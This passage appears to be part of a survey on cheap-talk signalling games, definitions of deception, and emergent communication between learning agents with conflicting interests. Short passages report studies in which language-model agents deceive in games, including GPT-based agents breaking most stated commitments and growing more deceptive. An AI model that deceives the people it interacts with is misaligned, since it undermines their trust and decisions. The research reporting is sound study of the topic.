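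Take b = 0.1 and let the sender say only "low" or "high", with "low" for every state below some cutoff c. With squared losses, the receiver does best to choose the average of the states that fit the message, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". The sender prefers whichever of these actions is closer to θ + b. At the cutoff it must be indifferent, since otherwise it would want to change its message in states just to one side. The sender's ideal action at the cutoff, c + b, therefore lies halfway between the two actions:

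c + b = ½[c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and the receiver's actions are 0.15 and 0.65. In state 0.3 the sender wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions. In state 0.2 it wants 0.3, a little above 0.15, but saying "high" would move the receiver all the way to 0.65, so the sender does better to say "low". The sender is honest because the code doesn't let it exaggerate by a small amount.

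A code with more messages needs the same indifference at every cutoff. If x, c and y are neighbouring boundaries, c + b must lie halfway between (x + c)/2 and (c + y)/2, which gives

y − c = (c − x) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1, the second of three intervals would be 0.4 longer than the first, and the third would be 0.8 longer than the first. These extra lengths add up to 1.2, but the whole range of states has length 1, so b = 0.1 allows at most two messages. In general, the extra lengths in a code with N intervals add up to 2bN(N − 1), which must be less than 1. Two intervals therefore require b < 0.25. At b = 0.25, the "low" interval has length zero and only babbling remains.

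| Bias b | Most messages | Cutoffs | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | none needed | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The losses in the table come from the variance that remains after the message. A state spread evenly over an interval of length w has variance w²/12. A receiver that learns nothing chooses 0.5 and expects to lose 1/12, or about 0.083. With b = 0.1, it hears "low" 30% of the time and "high" 70% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. An honest message that only distinguishes "low" from "high" therefore removes more than 60% of the loss.

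Wolitzky shows that the sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus b². At b = 0.1 it falls from 0.093 under babbling to 0.041 with the two-message code, and it would be only 0.01 if the receiver knew the state. The sender therefore suffers from its own temptation to exaggerate. Before seeing the state, it would gladly bind itself to tell the truth, but cheap talk binds nobody. (Costly signals and evidence that the receiver can check are ways around this.)

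Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general assumptions, every equilibrium divides the states into intervals in essentially this way. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) replaced some incorrect steps in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

The figure of 0.25 applies only to this model, and other kinds of conflict allow more or less honesty. If the only possible states are 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, as in one of Wolitzky's examples, the sender can report the state exactly as long as b is no more than 1/8. The smallest possible overstatement is ¼, which is too large to benefit a sender with so small a bias.

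How much can be said honestly also depends on what the message is about. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants to sell one of them, but doesn't care which. The buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller can't credibly praise a good, because it would do so whatever the quality, but it has no reason to lie about which of the two is better. Learning which is better raises the buyer's expected value for that good from 1/2 to 2/3 and makes a sale more likely, so both gain.

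*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives an example of deliberate vagueness with three states. Sender and receiver agree on the best act in s3. In s1 and s2, the receiver has a different favourite act for each state, which is worth 10 to the receiver and 2 to the sender. A third act is worth 8 to the receiver and 10 to the sender in either state. The sender uses one message for both s1 and s2, so the receiver cannot tell them apart and picks the third act, which guarantees it 8.

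In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) concludes that a wider channel will not produce finer messages between trained agents whose rewards partly conflict. This is right about equilibria in the model, where the limit on N depends on b, not on the number of available symbols. Garrido-Merchán also suggests that the amount trained agents communicate measures how far their rewards diverge. That does not follow, because agents can fail to communicate at any level of bias.

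### Babbling or the informative code

Like every cheap-talk game, this one has a babbling equilibrium for any value of b, in which the sender sends messages at random and the receiver always chooses 0.5.

So at b = 0.1 the game has two kinds of equilibrium, babbling and the two-message code, and both players expect to do better with the code. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that players would settle on the most informative equilibrium. Chen, Kartik and Sobel later reached the same conclusion with an argument about a sender that sees the lowest possible state. Wolitzky describes this later argument, as does Sobel (2007) in *Signaling Games*.

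In state 0, the sender wants an action of 0.1. Under babbling it gets 0.5, but if it could convince the receiver that the state was 0, it would get 0, which is much closer. This claim seems believable because the sender's bias is upward, so babbling looks unstable. In the two-message code, the same sender gets 0.15 by saying "low" and would do worse by revealing the state. With a uniform state and squared losses, the equilibrium with the most intervals is the only one in which the sender in the lowest state has no reason to reveal it.

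The argument works only if the receiver would understand the sender's confession. In the basic model, as Sobel notes, messages have no meaning outside their use in an equilibrium, and under babbling no message means "the state is 0". One way to justify the test is to give messages literal meanings and allow a small chance that the sender simply reports the truth and a small chance that the receiver simply believes what it hears. Farrell and Rabin's case against babbling, described in the first section, rests on a similar premise, the rich-language assumption, which holds that cheap talk can fail because the receiver disbelieves it but not because the receiver doesn't understand it.

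The theory's best reason to expect the informative equilibrium depends on a condition that independent learners do not meet, so it does not apply to a pair that is still building a language.

### Common interest in randomly generated games

The Crawford–Sobel model has a single kind of conflict, a constant bias in one direction. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, studied a much wider range of games, each with three equally likely states and three possible acts. They compared how the two players rank the acts in each state. Three acts make three pairs, so each game has nine comparisons. A pair is discordant if the sender prefers one act and the receiver prefers the other. Their measure of common interest, C, is the fraction of the nine pairs that are not discordant, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the players disagree about two pairs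 in the first state, none in the second and all three in the third. That makes five discordant pairs, so C is 4/9.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez drew every payoff at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99 and collected 1,500 games at each level of C. They then searched each game by computer for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts had some mutual information with the states. This requires the sender to send informative messages and the receiver to use them.

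The share of games with at least one such equilibrium rose steadily with C. At low levels only a small minority had one, though the search method may have missed some. Surprisingly, a few games had one even at C = 0, where the players rank the acts in opposite order in every state. The following game is a simplified example. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
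|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| a2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| a3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In equilibrium, the sender sends m1 in s1, m2 in s3, and either signal with equal probability in s2. The receiver does a1 after m1. After m2, it does a2 two thirds of the time and a3 otherwise.

If the receiver knew that the state was s1, it would switch to a3 and earn 6 instead of 5, leaving the sender with 0. But a third of all m1 messages come from s2, where a3 would earn the receiver nothing, so it does better with a1. The ambiguity of m1 protects the sender from being exploited. In s1 the sender earns 5 by sending m1 and would average 4 by sending m2. In the other two states, it earns 2 with either message.

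The acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58. Yet neither player gains from this, since the sender averages 3 and the receiver about 3.33, exactly what they would get if the receiver ignored every message and always did a1. The code is also very fragile, because the receiver can start doing a1 after m2 without lowering its payoff, and the information then disappears. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found other games at C = 0 in which informative signalling is harder to lose. Still, information at equilibrium is weaker evidence of successful communication than it seems.

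C also doesn't measure how much the players like each act. In s1 of this game, a1 is second best for both players but almost as good as their favourites, so it is an acceptable compromise. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez built a stricter measure that also compares each payoff with the player's average in that state, and again found informative equilibria in games where it equals zero. They make no such claim about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Wolitzky notes that no equilibrium in such a game gives either player more than babbling does.

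High common interest does not guarantee informative signalling. In roughly a ninth of games with C = 1, the same act is best in every state, so the receiver has no use for messages. This is a stronger version of the 70:30 game in the previous section, where one act was usually best.

### Which codes learners will reach

The definition of an equilibrium does not specify how the players could reach it. Huttegger and Zollman (2013) make the same criticism of biology's standard equilibrium concepts, which show that a population would resist invaders but not that it was likely to evolve. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez acknowledge that an evolutionary process may not easily reach the equilibria they counted.

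*Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether a game has any equilibrium better for the receiver than babbling is NP-hard, so no known method, even a direct search, is fast for all large games. A babbling equilibrium takes no effort to find. Agents may still learn quickly in small or well-structured games, and the paper mentions a study in which reinforcement learners with squared losses converged on the best equilibrium.

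In a follow-up, *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2016) let strategies evolve in games with different degrees of common interest. The degree of common interest strongly predicted how much information passed between sender and receiver, although in rare cases a good deal still passed when the players had almost no common interest.

According to the first section, a receiver that has been misled learns to ignore all messages. In the Crawford–Sobel game with b = 0.1, a receiver that understands the two-message code does better by treating each message as a vague but honest report. Both this code and babbling would last if the agents reached them. Two learners that start without a code are already close to babbling, but to reach the two-message code they must agree on a cutoff and on which symbol means "low".

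## Why conflict at the start can stop agents from listening

Two learners that are still agreeing on a code have gained little from communicating, and conflicting interests can eliminate even that small gain. According to the argument in the first section, the sender learns to mislead whenever this benefits it, the receiver responds by ignoring all messages, and the sender then has no reason to send informative ones. Each step holds only under certain conditions.

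### Deception before there is a code

Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, which depends on a message's accepted meaning, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets the message. Either can happen without the other. Agents that start without a shared language have no accepted meanings and therefore cannot lie. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, note that the standard cheap-talk model contains no liars for the same reason.

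Biologists who study animal signals define deception by its effects. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapt a definition by Searcy and Nowicki. A sender deceives if the receiver registers something, Y, and responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X, when X is false. The adapted definition also covers withholding a signal. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, which is hard to ascribe to a machine, or harm to the receiver, so a white lie counts. But the sender must benefit, which separates deception from error. Suppose that in s1 the sender sends the usual message for s2, and the receiver wrongly does a2. This is an error if both lose by it and deception if the sender gains, even though the message and the receiver's loss are the same in both cases.

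In *Signals*, Skyrms defines a message as misinformation if it makes a false state seem more likely or the true one less likely, and as deceptive if the sender also sends it systematically and benefits while the receiver is made worse off. This definition is too broad here because it would count the deliberately vague sender in the previous section as deceptive. That sender uses one message for both s1 and s2, so in s1 the message makes s2 seem more likely, and the receiver earns 8 instead of 10. Yet the receiver knows exactly how the sender uses the message and does best to act on it. The receiver would learn to stop listening only if acting on messages left it worse off than ignoring them.

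Under any of the definitions of deception based on effects, a receiver can be deceived only if it responds to signals. *Animal signals* (Krebs and Dawkins, 1984) describes signals as the product of manipulation and mind-reading evolving together. It argues similarly that an animal whose senses are tuned to reading another animal gives that animal a way to manipulate it.

We can calculate this incentive in the two-state game. Let L be the probability that the receiver does a1 after m1, minus the probability that it does a1 after m2. In most rounds the sender earns 1 if the act is right, but in conflict rounds it earns 1 only if the act is wrong. The honest message therefore earns the sender L more on average than the misleading one in an ordinary round, and L less in a conflict round. At L = 0 both messages earn the same, and as the receiver begins to listen, the incentive to mislead in conflict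 rounds grows as fast as the incentive to be honest in ordinary ones. The sender can act on both incentives only if it can recognise conflict rounds. If it cannot, and they make up a share s of all rounds, honesty earns it (1 − 2s)L more on average, so it learns to be honest as long as s is below one half.

Independent learners learn a code while using it, so the receiver also learns from rounds in which the sender misleads it. Even a sender that means to deceive benefits from a working code, and Meidinger (2018), in *Cooperation and evolution of meaning in senders-receivers games*, argues that agents must acquire a common meaning before they can use messages honestly or manipulatively, and that neither side is tempted to cheat at this first stage. This is a good objection to the claim that early conflict can stop agents from listening, but only if agents learn the code before they use it.

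*Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, gives the example of a speaker who says "dog" while pointing to a dog four fifths of the time and to a tree otherwise. A child could conclude that the word has a loose meaning or that the speaker sometimes lies. Hearing other speakers use the word would show which is right. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes a shopper who buys 5 kg of rice and finds only 2 kg in the bag. The shopper blames the vendor but still trusts the label "5 kg" elsewhere, as long as such fraud is rare. Two agents that talk only to each other can't check a signal against how others use it.

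### How much lying a code can survive

In the earlier game, where s1 occurs in 70% of rounds, following the messages beats always doing a1 only if the messages are right more than 70% of the time.

Let q be the accuracy of the code when the sender means to inform. In a share s of rounds, equally often in either state, interests conflict and the sender reverses its message. The receiver cannot tell which rounds these are. A message is then right if the sender meant to inform and made no mistake, or if it meant to mislead and did make one:

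accuracy = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s = q − (2q − 1)s.

| Share of conflict rounds, s | Accuracy of a young code (q = 0.75) | Accuracy of a settled code (q = 0.9) | q needed before listening pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Following the settled code is worthwhile until a quarter of rounds are conflict rounds, but following the young code stops being worthwhile at a tenth. The young code reaches its limit sooner because its accuracy starts only 5 percentage points above what the receiver can achieve without it, compared with 20 points for the settled code. Each attempted lie reduces the young code's accuracy by less, because the sender more often tells the truth by mistake, but this does not make up for the smaller starting advantage.

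The last column shows the same effect for a pair that is still learning. With s = 0.2, a code must be 0.83 accurate, instead of 0.70, before the receiver has reason to listen. Below 0.70 the receiver would ignore even an honest sender, so the lies change its decision only when the code's accuracy is between 0.70 and 0.83. This fits a result in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), where self-interested agents could use messages with a built-in meaning but not messages without one.

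The calculation assumes that the sender misleads as well as it informs, which is unlikely early on. If a fifth of rounds are conflict rounds, the sender gets four times as much practice at informing as at misleading. Suppose its honest messages are right 75% of the time, but it sends the wrong message in only 60% of conflict rounds. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68, still too low. If the sender has learned nothing about conflict rounds and sends random messages in them, accuracy is exactly 0.70. The early code can therefore fail without deception, because the sender has no reason to be informative in conflict rounds.

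The receiver's default action matters even more than the lies. If the states are equally likely, a receiver that ignores the messages is right only half the time, and both codes remain useful until s reaches 0.5. Above that, the receiver can gain by reversing the messages. A sender that misleads in 80% of rounds reveals as much as one that misleads in 20%, until it notices and changes its behaviour. The objection that systematic lies are informative is therefore correct in this game. It is weaker in the 70:30 game, where reversing even a perfect code helps only when s is above 0.7. The argument about early conflict depends on the receiver being able to do well without listening.

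Conflict can still slow learning when there is no such default. With equally likely states and q = 0.55, a receiver that follows an honest sender is right 5 percentage points more often than one that guesses. If the sender misleads in 30% of rounds, the advantage falls to 2 points, and the receiver needs about six times as many rounds to distinguish it from luck.

The receiver in these examples also has to choose between two acts. Suppose instead that it could pick any number from 0 to 1, and that its loss was the squared distance between its pick and the correct number, which is 0 in s1 and 1 in s2. Without messages, it would pick 0.30. With messages of accuracy 0.6, it would pick 0.39 after the message for s2 and 0.22 after the message for s1, and its expected loss would fall by about 3%. A receiver that can adjust its act slightly gains from any informative message, so it has no threshold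 below which it should stop listening.

Finally, the receiver may learn which topics involve conflict. If all the conflict rounds concern one recognisable topic, it can do a1 whenever that topic comes up and follow the messages otherwise. With q = 0.75 and s = 0.2, it is then right 74% of the time, so the young code survives. Krebs and Dawkins expected a similar division among animals. As *Co-operative and competitive signalling* summarises their theory, animals with shared interests evolve quiet "conspiratorial whispers", while an arms race between animals with conflicting interests produces signals that take a lot of effort to make. But a receiver that has to discover which topics are safe must keep a separate record for each topic, so it has fewer rounds from which to learn about each one.

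### After the receiver stops listening

Cheap talk has no direct effect on reward. Garrido-Merchán points out that the sender can therefore learn from its messages only through the receiver's behaviour. When L falls to zero, the sender has no more reason to mislead than to inform. It may well stop lying, but it does not develop a good code. Its messages drift, and an entropy bonus pushes them towards randomness.

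The sender can lose its incentive to signal even when the agents' interests don't conflict. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes a cooperative game in which the sender must convey one of two equally likely messages through its choice of action. Its three actions give rewards of 4, 3 and 0. The receiver sees the action and guesses the message, and a correct guess adds ζ to the reward. If the sender first learns always to take the action worth 4, the receiver can only guess at random, and the pair's average reward is 4 + ζ/2. They could get an average of 3.5 + ζ if the sender used the action worth 3 for one of the messages, which is better whenever ζ is above 1. But if the sender tries this once the receiver ignores its actions, it loses 1 each time it takes the action worth 3, and the receiver's guesses don't improve.

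Exploration by the receiver does not necessarily help. Suppose it chooses an act at random in 10% of rounds, whatever the message. L is still zero, so the sender still learns nothing. The receiver can learn something only if the messages still vary with the state. In the 70:30 game, suppose the conflict has ended and the sender's messages are right 80% of the time. A receiver that tries a2 after the message for s2 will succeed 63% of the time, so it has good reason to listen again. If the messages have become random, a2 will succeed only 30% of the time, and the receiver is right to keep ignoring them.

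Exploration by the sender can help more if the receiver responds well to small differences. In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a learning sender faces a receiver that makes the best use of whatever the messages reveal and can make small adjustments to its action. Senders that started from complete babbling learned highly informative codes. Their final welfare scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.995, almost the same as the 0.985 to 0.997 for senders that started by revealing everything. When both agents learn independently, the sender does not have such a receiver at the start, because the receiver also has to learn to interpret the messages.

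The sender's exploration also makes the receiver cautious about every message, because some are random. Suppose the states are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a fifth of messages are random. After the message for 0.8, the receiver's best choice is 0.74. To get the receiver to choose 0.8, the sender has to send the message for 0.875, even if their interests coincide. This exaggeration makes the receiver even more cautious. *The Algorithmic Advantage* reports that senders nearly always escaped such traps if they reduced their experimentation very slowly to a very low level.

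### Four causes of unreliable messages

A receiver that loses reward by following a message does not learn why the message was wrong. The table compares four ways a sender can be unreliable in the 70:30 game. Each limit is the share of rounds at which following the messages stops being worthwhile.

| Cause | What happens in the affected rounds | Limit for a young code (q = 0.75) | Limit for a settled code (q = 0.9) |
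|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The message is random | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Changing meanings | The sender uses the opposite code and the receiver does not know | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Concealment | The sender uses a third symbol, whatever the state | None | None |
| Misleading messages | The sender reverses the message because interests conflict | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Concealment does the least damage here. The third symbol carries no information about the state, so the receiver does a1 and is right 70% of the time, as it would be without messages. The sender's other messages are as reliable as before. With only two symbols, the sender can still conceal the state by sending the message for s1 in both states. The receiver then does a1 in those rounds, so again there is no limit. If the sender always uses the message for s2 instead, the receiver does a2 and is wrong in 70% of those rounds, and the limits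 are about 0.11 for the young code and 0.33 for the settled one.

Changing meanings and misleading messages have the same limits because the receiver gets the opposite of what it expects in both cases, but they differ in timing. A new meaning usually lasts for a while, so a receiver that gives more weight to recent rounds can catch up unless the meaning keeps changing. Misleading messages occur when the sender would gain from the receiver's mistake. Kenton and colleagues observe that the designers of an AI system can check whether a response benefits the system, because they control and can measure its training objective, whereas the receiver usually sees only its own reward.

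The style of a message may not help listeners detect deception either. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines agents playing Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid being found out. It distinguishes concealment, falsification and equivocation (evasive vagueness). All three were most closely associated with instructions about the task, so the agents tended to deceive while talking much as they usually did.

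### Whether a sender will protect its reputation

The senders in these examples mislead whenever doing so benefits them in the current round. If the same agents meet repeatedly, a sender that lies can lose its influence later. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation, repeated interaction and a reliable record among the things economists have found can make cheap talk credible.

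In the 70:30 game, the sender has less to lose by lying while the code is young, which supports the argument about early conflict. Suppose a fifth of rounds are conflict rounds and the receiver ignores the sender forever after one lie. With the settled code, a sender that is always honest earns an average of 0.74 per round, and one that is ignored earns 0.62. A lie gains the sender 0.8 immediately, so lying increases its total reward only if fewer than seven rounds remain. With the young code, the honest sender earns 0.65, only 0.03 more than an ignored one. A lie gains 0.5, so lying increases the total reward if fewer than 17 rounds remain. A sender that expected the code to improve would value the receiver's trust more, but a learner that adjusts only to the current round's reward does not consider future improvement.

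Agents that already know a language respond differently to repeated play. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studied agents built on language models over ten rounds of six games. In a game called Diners, agents built on Claude broke fewer and fewer of their stated commitments, and their trust rose, while agents built on GPT broke 90–100% of theirs throughout. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT agents became more deceptive over time.

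A sender can keep the receiver's attention without being fully honest. In Garrido-Merchán's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions and commits in advance to an investigation that reports guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants reported as guilty are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, which is 60% of all defendants. He follows the prosecutor's reports but is right only 70% of the time, the same as if he had acquitted everybody.

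A code can also form while agents are deceiving each other. Wang and Steels, in *Self-Interested Agents Can Bootstrap Symbolic Communication If They Punish Cheaters*, simulated ten agents that had to agree on names for ten objects. In each game, the sender knows which of two objects hides a prize and names one of them. If it names the right one and the receiver finds the prize, both get 0.6. If it names the wrong one, the sender gets 1 if the receiver misses the prize; otherwise the receiver gets 1. The agents played tit-for-tat, cooperating with partners that seemed to have cooperated last time. They agreed on all ten names after about 5,000 games, although some pairs kept cheating each other.

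When receivers believed every message instead, the group never reached agreement. Wang and Steels also tested agents that always cheated as senders. One such agent did little harm, but three made agreement much harder to reach. Even in the successful runs, a receiver that earned nothing could not tell whether its partner had cheated or it had itself misunderstood the name, so relations between agents kept fluctuating.

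These simulations show that a language can form despite deception, but they leave out the conditions that make early conflict most dangerous. Either object could hide the prize, so receivers had no good default choice if they ignored the message. A receiver that distrusted the sender still used the message, by choosing the other object. The agents also did not have to learn how to deal with cheats, because Wang and Steels gave each of them a memory of its partners and the tit-for-tat rule, and started with a fully cooperative population.

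## Experiments with neural network agents whose interests conflict

Wang and Steels gave their agents a rule for dealing with cheats, but neural network agents usually have to learn everything from reward, including whether to listen. Cao and colleagues tested such agents in a bargaining game in 2018. The agents trained only on their own reward never developed a language, and later researchers disputed the reason.

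### Bargaining over peppers, cherries and strawberries

Two agents, A and B, divide a pool that contains up to five of each type of item. Each agent has a private value, from 0 to 10, for one unit of each type. They take turns, and A goes first. On its turn, an agent either accepts the other's latest proposal, which ends the game, or makes a new one. If they run out of turns, or agree on a division that needs more items than there are, both get nothing. The turn limit varies at random between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit A could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that B would have to accept to get anything.

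The agents had up to two channels. The proposal channel showed each agent the other's proposals, and a second channel carried short strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. When the proposal channel was closed, the agents still made proposals but couldn't see each other's, so an agent that accepted a division did so without seeing it.

Cao and colleagues rewarded self-interested agents for the value of their own items, and prosocial agents for the sum of both agents' values. They trained pairs from 20 random starting points and measured what fraction of the highest possible joint value the pairs reached.

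| Channels open | Self-interested pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Free symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Free symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The free symbols did not help self-interested pairs, whose messages mostly repeated a single symbol regardless of the items. A classifier used to infer the agents' private values from these messages was right 21% of the time for A and 25% for B, compared with 20% for blind guessing. For prosocial pairs, it was right 26% of the time for A and 81% for B. So B had learned to report its values in these pairs, and A presumably compared them with its own to find the best division.

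The classifier is better evidence of a language than the joint value is. Prosocial pairs reached a joint value of 0.95 without exchanging symbols, 0.18 more than self-interested pairs, and the symbols added only 0.04. A prosocial pair can do well without communicating if, for instance, one agent always takes everything it has any use for.

Self-interested agents did bargain when they could see each other's proposals. In one game the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. A opened by asking for four strawberries, though there was only one. B first asked for four peppers and two cherries, and later for four peppers and one cherry. That last split was worth 35 to B and 37 to A, a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

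A proposal has a fixed meaning, and it is also binding because the other agent can accept it. The proposal channel therefore solved both of Rayco's problems from the first section, understanding the message and having reason to believe it. The experiment did not include a channel with fixed meanings but no binding proposals, so its results don't establish whether fixed meanings alone are enough for self-interested agents to communicate.

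Prosocial pairs scored 0.99 with free symbols alone and 0.92 when they could also see each other's proposals. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents get stuck on an easy but mediocre solution that uses the proposals as a ready-made channel.

They suggest two reasons why the self-interested agents stayed silent. First, they read Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests differ by a finite amount. But the theory predicts coarser messages when the difference is small, so this explanation requires the bargainers' interests to conflict severely. Second, the agents had no memory of earlier games, so a liar had no reputation to lose.

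### A community of mixed motives

Cao and colleagues also trained one agent against a community of ten, either one or five of them prosocial and the rest self-interested. The agent played a random member in each batch of games, and both learned from the result. In some versions, the members had labels that identified them. In the final tests, the agent played only with the prosocial members.

A self-interested agent exploited these partners. With visible proposals and one prosocial member in the community, it got 81% of the maximum value available to it without name tags and 96% with them. With free symbols, it got at least 97% whether or not there were name tags.

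A prosocial agent that had only free symbols developed a language in one of eight settings, where it moved first, half the community was prosocial and nobody had a name tag. The joint value in that setting was 0.98. Cao and colleagues suspect that prosocial agents with name tags could recognise one another directly and ignore the messages.

So a code formed even though half of the agent's training partners had conflicting interests and the agent could not tell which ones. This is some evidence against the idea that early conflict always destroys a code, but it comes from a single setting, and the conflicting interests may not have led to misleading messages. If the self-interested members repeated one symbol, as the self-interested pairs had, they misled nobody. The community also did not share one language, since the same agent used quite different symbol patterns with different partners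 (correlations between −0.22 and 0.27).

### Conflict on a circle

In the bargaining game, it is hard to measure how much the agents' interests conflict, because the amount of conflict depends on their random values. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which a single number, b, sets the amount of conflict. The sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle, and sends the receiver a symbol. The receiver's target lies b degrees further round the circle, but the receiver sees only the symbol before picking a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

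At b = 0 the agents have the same target. At b = 180° their losses always add up to 180°, so one agent's loss can fall only if the other's rises. A receiver that learns nothing from the symbol will be 90° away from either target on average. An average loss below 90° for either agent therefore shows that the receiver got information from the symbol.

Noukhovitch and colleagues trained the agents independently at levels of bias from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. At each level they tried 100 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of symbols, and reported the best one, averaged over five random starting points. The agents' combined loss rose with the bias. At 120° they transferred information erratically and in negligible amounts. The results show that independent learners can build a code under partial conflict without any extra reward for communicating. They don't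 show how often this happens, because they come from only the best of the 100 combinations.

The rising losses also overstate how much information disappears. Suppose b = 60°, the sender's target is at 100° and the receiver's is at 160°. A perfectly informed receiver picks 160° and loses nothing, while the sender loses 60°. If it picks the halfway point, 130°, each loses 30°. The total is 60° either way and can't be lower, so this total would rise with b even if the receiver always knew its target exactly.

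The example also suggests why the messages fail at high bias. The sender loses b degrees if the receiver is fully informed and 90° if it is uninformed, so when b is above 90°, the sender would rather reveal nothing than everything. At b = 120°, both agents would benefit if the receiver stopped halfway between their targets, since each would lose 60° rather than 90°, but a receiver that can work out its own target has no reason to stop there.

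Noukhovitch and colleagues present their results as a confirmation of Crawford and Sobel. The trend is similar, but the agents cannot have reached the same kind of equilibrium. In the Crawford–Sobel game, each interval of states had to be 4b longer than the one before it. The same condition holds here, because the receiver's best choice is again the middle of the interval plus or minus the bias. But on a circle the last interval borders the first, so the lengths would have to keep growing all the way round and still return to where they began, which is impossible unless b is 0. If the receiver always responds to a symbol in the same way, as it did in these experiments, no informative code is stable at any positive bias. The agents generally did not settle on one policy, but their changing messages still carried information.

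The game also lacks the features that made early conflict so damaging in the previous section. A receiver that ignores the messages has no good default choice, because every point on the circle is equally likely to be its target. It can also adjust its choice by a few degrees, and it learns from the size of its error, not just from whether it was right. These agents' success is therefore consistent with the calculations for the 70:30 game, but it refutes the broader claim that agents whose interests partly conflict from the first round cannot develop informative messages.

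### When only one agent benefits

Information can also reach the receiver at the sender's expense. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the circular game with messages that were continuous numbers instead of symbols. These agents communicated better than those using symbols, judged by total loss. At biases of 120° and 150°, however, the receiver nearly always found its own target from the message, even though the sender had an interest in hiding it. The sender lost close to the full bias, more than the 90° it would have lost if no information had passed.

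They call this manipulation, a term biologists use for exploitation by either side, and reserve "communication" for exchanges in which both agents do better than they would without messages. In the circular game, that means both losses must be below 90°. For choosing between training settings, they recommend the sum of the squared losses instead of the plain sum, which favours an even split but does not guarantee one. With b = 60°, losses of 0° and 60° have the same sum as two losses of 30°, but the squares add up to 3,600 for the uneven split and 1,800 for the even one.

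The sender had been losing partly because its training worked badly. It drew its numbers from a bell curve whose centre and spread it had to learn. When Noukhovitch and colleagues had it learn the logarithm of the spread instead, far fewer runs ended with one agent exploiting the other. The original results are therefore weak evidence about what continuous messages do in general.

The test applies to the relationship as a whole, so a relationship can pass it despite a lot of deception. In the 70:30 game, for example, a sender using the settled code might try to mislead the receiver in the one round in five where their interests conflict. The receiver is still right slightly more often than if it ignored the messages, and the sender earns 0.90 per round instead of 0.62. This counts as communication because both benefit.

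### Why the bargainers stayed silent

Noukhovitch and colleagues then returned to the bargaining game. When proposals were visible, their self-interested agents divided the items almost evenly, much as in the original study. Without a communication channel, agent A took nearly everything in their version, whereas agent B did in the original.

The researchers who repeated the experiment could not reproduce the result with free symbols, despite several weeks of work and help from the original researchers. In the original, self-interested agents with free symbols had alternated in taking all the items, so their average shares were similar. In the new version, agent A dominated, as it did without a channel.

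Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether the symbols were too hard to learn by replacing them with a much easier channel, in which each agent could show or hide each of the three numbers in its proposal. To communicate, an agent only had to learn to show all three. B often showed its numbers, but A learned to hide all of its own, and the rewards were the same as with free symbols.

A had good reason to hide its proposals from B. A did well when B couldn't see them, because B learned to accept any offer rather than risk ending with nothing. When B could see them, A got only slightly more than an even share.

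This explanation fits the new results better than the original ones. If the agents in the original study took turns winning, neither was consistently ahead, so neither had the same lasting reason to hide. The failure to reproduce those results leaves their cause uncertain.

Noukhovitch and colleagues next required an agent to conclude a deal by making the same proposal as the other agent, instead of just accepting the latest one. This ruled out blind acceptance, and without a channel both agents did badly. With free symbols, both earned more on average than they did in silence, so the exchange passed the test for communication. Their rewards were still low and somewhat unstable.

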